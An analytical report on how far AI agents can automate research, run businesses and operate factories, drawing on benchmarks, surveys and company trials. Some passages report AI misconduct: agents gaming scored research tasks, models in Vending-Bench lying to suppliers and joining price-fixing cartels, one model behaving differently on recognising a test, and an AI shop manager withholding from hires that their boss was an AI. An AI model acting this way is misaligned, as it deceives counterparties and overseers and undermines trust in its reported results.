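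The AI model that completes the most tasks can cost more per success than a weaker one. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports how AI agents performed when the research firm SemiAnalysis tested them on long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of tasks at an average cost of $51.41 per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second, completing 10.9% at $16.29 per attempt. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $430 per success for Opus 5.5 and about $150 for Carbon, not counting the cost of checking the work. Every model scored zero in law, so lower prices would not have helped there.

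Companies use AI as help even when it is expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI still employs these researchers, though it presumably pays less than list price for its own models.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do everything that workers do. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a slightly stricter standard than human-level AI. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.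 In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Legal responsibility and a preference for human workers should not explain the difference. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. If the questions are read literally, the two dates should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, and if coordinating those tasks is itself a task, then machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

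One likely explanation is that people read "task" narrowly, as a piece of work with clear instructions and a definite end, such as writing a function or translating a page, whereas "occupation" also brings to mind months of context, difficult colleagues and problems outside the job description. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a very hard case in mind, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the hardest one.

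Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, did not know what caused the gap. Researchers gave both dates before AI could do software tasks lasting days, so they might well give earlier ones now. But if the narrow reading is right, the date for all tasks is too early for Davidson's purposes, because running a start-up or improving a factory includes much work that nobody would think to list as a task.

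## How much scientific research can AI do without people?

AI has the best chance of doing research alone when the whole project can be done on a computer, because nobody has to set up a physical experiment or wait for its results. The main examples are mathematics and research on AI itself. Even in these fields, AI's chances depend heavily on whether a computer can score the answer.

### Questions without a score

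In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data an AI model was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

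One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on the rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and 9 of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. People gave the agents no scientific advice. They stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft.

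The agents lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small datasets, some of them synthetic or picked by hand, and gave up when the results were negative. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed.

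The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never rethought the experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The rejections therefore don't show that AI can already judge research that it cannot yet produce.

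Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a further run on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to one company's model. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the result may not hold for those.

### Questions with a score

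The same Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study carried out largely at Anthropic. The agents had to use training to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the score with the other agents, which could build on the method. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

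For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

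The agents had an advantage in this comparison. They could see their scores and try again, and their result is the best of about 150 attempts, while the people got one attempt and no feedback. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also started some agents from a human researcher's idea, but those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction, so the agents apparently did not need a person's ideas on problems of this kind.

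But people had done important work before the agents started, by picking the ten faults, validating the tests and writing the rules. An agent soon knew whether its latest idea had worked, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Both studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the kind of question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much AI research is of the easier kind.

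Scores on well-defined scientific work are rising fast. According to R&D World, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents. The previous version scored 24.7%.

Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. They excluded those runs, but cheating they didn't detect could remain in the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses more on honest mistakes. It argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both people and other AI systems miss when they check it.

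### What the AI companies report about themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

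OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by stage of research. The agents were doing more at every stage than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale a system up. The agents have taken over all or nearly all of some kinds of human work. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them.

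In mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

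Anthropic put none of the work at AL5, the level an AI would have to reach to replace the researcher. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use, all without a person.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how fast Claude's abilities grew. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level. Anthropic also produced the ratings itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*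 that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Outside checks are rare. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The best exception so far is a study by METR, which had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data from August to late October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers there use Claude mainly as an assistant, not a replacement, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more. Readers cannot check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful.

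Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking other indicators, such as the share of companies' research spending that goes to capital such as computers rather than to salaries. That share should rise if machines are replacing researchers, but it would also rise if researchers simply ran larger experiments.

The people who remain already spend much of their time checking AI's work. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic study from October 2026, which estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in staff sessions could take more than half the working week.

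### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest science to automate, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formalised proof. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. It had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. By OpenAI's account, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

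Most of the results have not been fully checked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs not verified in Lean contain errors, possibly serious ones.

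Lean can show that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, and judge whether the result matters. That requires a paper people can read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Even if the proof is correct, other mathematicians will struggle to build on it.

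It is also unclear who chose the problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant, without the prompts. Some of the problems are so specialised that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. If they are right, the model chose what to study, a part of research that people still do at the AI companies. OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, so mathematicians can't tell which kinds of problems it still can't solve.

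Despite these doubts, the manuscripts are the best evidence that AI can carry out the central step of discovery by itself in at least one field. If most of them hold up, finding proofs will no longer limit progress on many problems, but understanding the proofs and deciding which ones matter could.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated researchers make quick progress in research done on a computer partly because each experiment is short. Suppose five agents test 150 ideas over 30 rounds, with each agent testing one idea per round. They finish in 15 hours if a round takes half an hour, but they need five years if each round is a battery test that takes two months. A laboratory could test all 150 ideas at once, but then no experiment could benefit from the results of another.

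A self-driving laboratory is meant to shorten the time between experiments by having robots carry out each one and software use the results to choose the next. The best-known early example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its robots mixed ingredients, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray patterns of the products. Software interpreted the patterns and proposed a new recipe when one failed. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

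In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined X-ray patterns from A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that its software had often mistaken known compounds, in which different elements share positions at random, for new ones in which each element has its own position. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. The robots had done the bench work, but the project was weakest at checking what they had made.

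FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, has an AI system called Robin. In 2025, Robin proposed that an existing eye drug, ripasudil, might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the bench work. The results in cells were promising, but the drug is still a long way from being a treatment for the disease and would have to be tested in patients.

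A 2026 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the process. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a 40% fall in the cost of making the protein. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and people had chosen a goal with a clear score, the cost per gram. The task was therefore more like those given to Chen and colleagues' agents than the open questions that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed to handle. The companies demonstrated the saving on only one protein.

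In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. OpenAI claims to have solved part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who were working on the problem accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. If a model starts from years of other people's unpublished work, its success is much weaker evidence of what it could do without those people.

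### Slow people and slow experiments

Drug development shows most clearly why replacing scientists would not remove every delay. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) then reported a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average in the group with the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so only a larger trial can show whether the drug works.

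About three and a half years passed between the first human dose and the publication of these results, although each patient in the trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the remaining time went to earlier safety tests, setting up trial sites, finding patients and analysing data. People do much of that work, and AI could speed it up.

Suppose a trial needs 300 patients. Twenty hospitals each recruit one patient a month, so recruitment takes 15 months. Doctors then follow the last patient for a year, and paperwork and analysis take another six months.

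| Change to the trial | Recruitment | Follow-up | Paperwork and analysis | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 6 | 33 |
| AI does the paperwork and analysis almost instantly | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27 |
| AI also finds suitable patients twice as fast | 7.5 | 12 | 0 | 19.5 |
| A blood test also predicts the outcome after three months | 7.5 | 3 | 0 | 10.5 |

Paperwork and analysis are slow because there are too few people to do them, so AI that replaces people would remove the delay. AI could speed up part of recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients, but it can't create more patients with a rare disease, and nurses would still have to examine the ones it found. Follow-up is an experimental bottleneck because, like the battery's ageing test, it takes just as long whoever does the work. AI could shorten it by discovering something like the blood test, but it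 would need data from earlier patients to show that the new test could be trusted.

Experiments also slow down research done on computers. OpenAI notes that the supply of computing power is one of the limits on its research, and that this limit may matter more as others disappear. An AI that replaced every researcher at the company would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

AI might also reduce the number of trials that fail. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of these drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. The historical average is much lower. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is roughly the historical average. Few drugs had been tested, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules and was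 not yet much better than earlier methods at choosing which biological process to target.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Jones takes up this idea of "marginal returns to intelligence" in his model of research. In the essay it comes from, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of AI systems that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and lists five things that would still hold them back:

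- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has ended.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and more intelligence alone would not supply the measurements.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
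- **Constraints from people.** Laws, safety requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits can all delay a technology that works.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip of a given size can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei's list omits a shortage of scientists because he assumes there isn't one, so it is a good guide to the delays that would remain after AI had replaced every researcher. The first two items are experimental bottlenecks, and the blood test in the invented trial would ease one of them. Constraints from people are different because a regulator may require a year of follow-up even after scientists have found a faster test.

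Amodei expects that AI will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in optimism, but he supports his view by arguing that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients and a lot of time. The Covid-19 vaccines worked so well that trials showed it within months.

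The statistics support him up to a point. A drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients with the same confidence, because the number needed falls with the square of the size of the effect. In the invented trial, 75 patients would be enough, and the same hospitals could recruit them in under four months. The year of follow-up might also be shorter if the benefit appeared sooner, but rare or delayed side effects would still take as long to appear. And AI would first have to find drugs that work much better than today's, and second-phase results up to 2024 did not yet show that it had.

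## Can AI start and run a company?

A new drug or battery reaches people only if some organisation makes and sells it, and the chemist in the battery example had to create one. She and her colleague spotted demand when a delivery firm complained about its vans, then built a product, raised money and hired an engineer. They also had to sell to a van maker, negotiate with suppliers, and change their plans when the buyer wanted a flatter cell.

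Since 2025, AI agents have run several small shops and have done most of these tasks at least once. The people behind each trial chose the kind of business and provided the starting capital, so the trials are better evidence about running a company than about founding one.

### A shop in an office fridge

The first well-documented trial took place at Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by putting it in charge of businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold snacks from a small fridge for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the AI, acted as its wholesaler.

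The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the AI replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, the AI agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it also claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

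Other early deployments did no better. Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase of the office experiment went much better. The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, opened branches in New York and London, and had few loss-making weeks by the end. This was partly because the models were better, but people had also given Claude software that showed what each item had cost, and had instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Anthropic considered requiring these checks one of the most useful changes.

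Adding an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase. They also stopped the AI from making bad deals. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both the shopkeeper and its AI boss were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

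Customers who tried to exploit the AI could still bankrupt it. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try a version in their newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

### A simulated year in business

Real shops are slow and differ from one another, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, that gives every model the same business. The AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

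Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, against $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results and costs for the leading models and two newer Claude models:

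| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the AI for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | not given |

Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than the older Opus 5, although it led the freelance-work leaderboard in October. Evidently, a model that is good at finishing a project to a client's brief isn't necessarily good at running a business.

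Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate doesn't come from people playing the simulation, but if it is about right, the best AI makes a quarter of what a skilled person could. The AI's low cost doesn't make up for the difference. On these figures, an owner would make more with the person than with Astra as long as the person cost less than about $48,000 a year, and running one vending machine takes only a small part of a person's working time. The best score has been rising by about $820 a month. At that pace, AI would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though assuming a steady rise is a crude way to forecast.

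The AI makes some of this money dishonestly. All three models that Andon Labs added in September lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. Opus 5 had earlier proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six games it played against other AI-run machines. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, so a high score doesn't require lying. Outside the simulation, suppliers talk to each other, and a company that invents quotes may soon have trouble getting credit.

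A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in November, recalled details of the paper describing the benchmark. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. Its low score may understate how well it would run a real shop.

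### A lease, a payroll and very few customers

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run it at a profit. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about what to sell, how the shop should look and whom to hire. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people, but did not tell them at the start that their only boss would be an AI. It also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

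Andon's founders signed the lease themselves and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. (Many countries also require at least one of a company's directors to be a person.) Andon formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so no one's wages depend on Luna's decisions. The staff greet customers, restock the shelves and watch for shoplifters.

After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites a *New York Times* report. Luna by then had three employees and had approved every request for time off, including some made so late that the shop had to close. It had also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. An employee said that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that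 in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written itself.

It is hard to know how much of the loss the AI caused. Four months' rent alone, at $7,500 a month, comes to $30,000, and many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months. Andon did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison, and its founders said from the start that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative. But the shop's main problem seems to be a lack of demand, and Luna chose its stock of greeting cards, books, food and candles. A reporter who visited in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

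Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said early on that Luna could do each shopkeeping task individually. He wondered whether making a profit took something more strategic, in remarks repeated in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. The other founder, Lukas Petersson, later told the *New York Times* that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an AI agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was optimistic after two weeks. The only sales figure, from Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, is 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000), which doesn't show whether the café made a profit. Mona knowingly lost money on one event for publicity. Both the shop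 and the café also attract visitors and journalists because an AI runs them, an advantage they could not count on if AI-run businesses were common.

### Building a product with one person

AI has gone much further in building the product, another of the founder's tasks, at least when the product is software. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, described porting it to the programming language Rust with AI writing the code and one engineer supervising, the kind of work that would once have taken a team.

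A port is a favourable case, however, because the old program already shows what the new one has to do. The AI can run both and compare the results, much as the agents that corrected faults in small language models could check their scores. Customers already use the product, so nobody has to find out whether they want it. The founders of the battery company had no finished cell to copy, and for several months they didn't know that their prototype had the wrong chemistry.

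If one person with AI can build what used to take a team, more people should start companies alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that solo founders launched many more new products after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that these products combined features in more varied ways. But much of the increase came from products that their makers put little into and soon abandoned. Teams kept their lead among the best products, and the gap between the number of new products and their quality widened.

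Today's coding agents are far stronger than ChatGPT was in 2022, so a solo founder may now be able to make a much better product. But besides sharing the work, the members of a founding team know different customers and can talk each other out of bad ideas.

### Advice that helped only some owners

The most direct evidence on business judgement is a randomised trial of an AI adviser for entrepreneurs in Kenya, run by Otis and colleagues. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that access to the adviser had no significant effect on revenues and profits on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial gained from the adviser, while those who had been doing badly ended up worse off.

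This is the opposite of the pattern in many other jobs, where AI helps the weakest workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a study of online sales in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. It suggests that weaker workers benefit when AI supplies expertise they lack, or when AI can do the task reliably. The Kenyan owners, by contrast, got open-ended advice and had to decide which of it to follow. An AI might advise a shopkeeper to cut prices, advertise and extend credit, and each suggestion could help some shops but seriously harm hers.

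Judgement may not be the whole explanation, because owners who were already doing well probably had more money to spend on a good suggestion and could better afford a bad one. The trial also tested AI as a help to owners, not as a replacement. But an AI that ran the business alone would still have to choose among its own suggestions, without an owner to reject the bad ones.

### Better judgement or more attempts?

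One view is that founding a company depends on trust, local knowledge and judgement that no dataset contains. The battery company's investors may have invested because they had seen the chemist keep earlier promises. A depot manager might admit over lunch, but never in writing, that his drivers will not plug in their vans at midday. The Kenyan trial and the San Francisco shop fit this view.

But an AI could gather some of this knowledge by asking people, as Luna did when it interviewed job applicants. It could also earn trust by keeping its promises for long enough, though the lies AIs told in Vending-Bench give people a reason to distrust them. Judgement may be the hardest of the three to acquire, because founders often wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and even then can't tell what would have happened otherwise.

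On the second view, judging each idea well matters less when AI labour is cheap, because founders can try many more ideas and keep the ones that work. Suppose one in ten of an experienced founder's ideas succeeds, but only one in a hundred of an AI's. The labour for each attempt costs $500,000 if people do it and $10,000 if AI does. Some attempts also have other costs, such as materials, laboratory tests or rent.

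| Who chooses the idea and does the work | Other costs per attempt | Total cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | none | $500,000 | $5 million |
| AI | none | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Founder | $200,000 | $700,000 | $7 million |
| AI | $200,000 | $210,000 | $21 million |

With no other costs, the AI is far cheaper despite its poor judgement. Once the other costs exceed about $44,000 per attempt, the founder is cheaper. The second view is therefore most convincing for software, where an attempt needs little besides labour, and least convincing for drugs, batteries and other things people must physically make and test. The surge of short-lived products after ChatGPT fits this pattern.

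In a third arrangement, not shown in the table, the founder chooses the ideas and AI does the work. If choosing takes little of the founder's time, a success costs about $100,000, or $2.1 million with the other costs included, far less than in either of the other arrangements. So even if AI labour becomes almost free, companies would have good reason to keep people with good judgement until AI can choose as well as they can. The number of companies would then depend on how many ideas those people could consider.

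Customers also have to choose which products to try. A van maker can test only a few new cells a year, so if a thousand AI-run start-ups each sent it a sample, someone there would have to decide which ones were worth testing.

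## Can AI run and improve a factory?

The battery company in the earlier example needed a year to get its new factory working well. A factory like this needs people for three jobs. Operators run the machines, which includes loading parts and clearing jams. Managers schedule the work, plan maintenance, check quality, hire staff and deal with suppliers. Engineers and experienced workers improve the process, so that the same equipment makes more or better cells. The summary of Davidson's 2021 report on Coefficient Giving's website lists "running and upgrading factories" among the things AI would need to be able to do, which covers all three jobs.

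### Operating the machines

Machines already do much of the work of operating factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Conventional robots could neither see nor think, as Binder puts it, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. Such a robot can weld the same joint all day, but it may miss a part that is a few centimetres out of place.

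If the work hardly varies, a factory can run for long stretches with nobody there. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, says its robots have made parts for other robots unattended for up to 30 days. People still have to set up the machines, repair breakdowns and prepare the line for new products. Many automated plants probably need more attention than Fanuc's, though good public data on them are scarce. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a plant where unattended runs of six hours or more were common, but some groups of machines needed frequent help.

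AI can also control an industrial process directly. Chemical plants have long used automatic controllers that each keep one quantity, such as a temperature, close to a target. Some equipment behaves too unpredictably for these controllers, so operators adjust its valves by hand. In 2022, the Japanese chemical company JSR let an AI from Yokogawa, which makes control systems, run one such distillation column for 35 days. The companies, which both had an interest in a good result, reported that the column made good product throughout and used its waste heat well. This was a favourable case for AI, because people had set the targets and sensors continuously measured how close the column was to them.

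Robots that could cope with variation would be most useful in factories that already exist. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* explains that most car plants have aisles, heights and handles designed for people, and that rebuilding them for conventional robots often costs more than the robots. A humanoid robot might work there without any rebuilding. Centrum.cz and Soha's *Các hãng xe lớn đẩy mạnh ứng dụng robot hình người* describe these trials and plans:

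| Robot | Carmaker and site | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina | placing sheet-metal parts for welding | pilot ended in 2025 |
| Figure 03 | BMW, South Carolina | taking loose parts from bins and putting them on carts in assembly order | trial |
| AEON | BMW, Leipzig | battery assembly and making components | trial |
| Apollo | Mercedes-Benz, Berlin | moving parts and making first quality checks | trial |
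| Atlas | Hyundai, Georgia (US) | sorting parts, later assembly | planned from 2028 |

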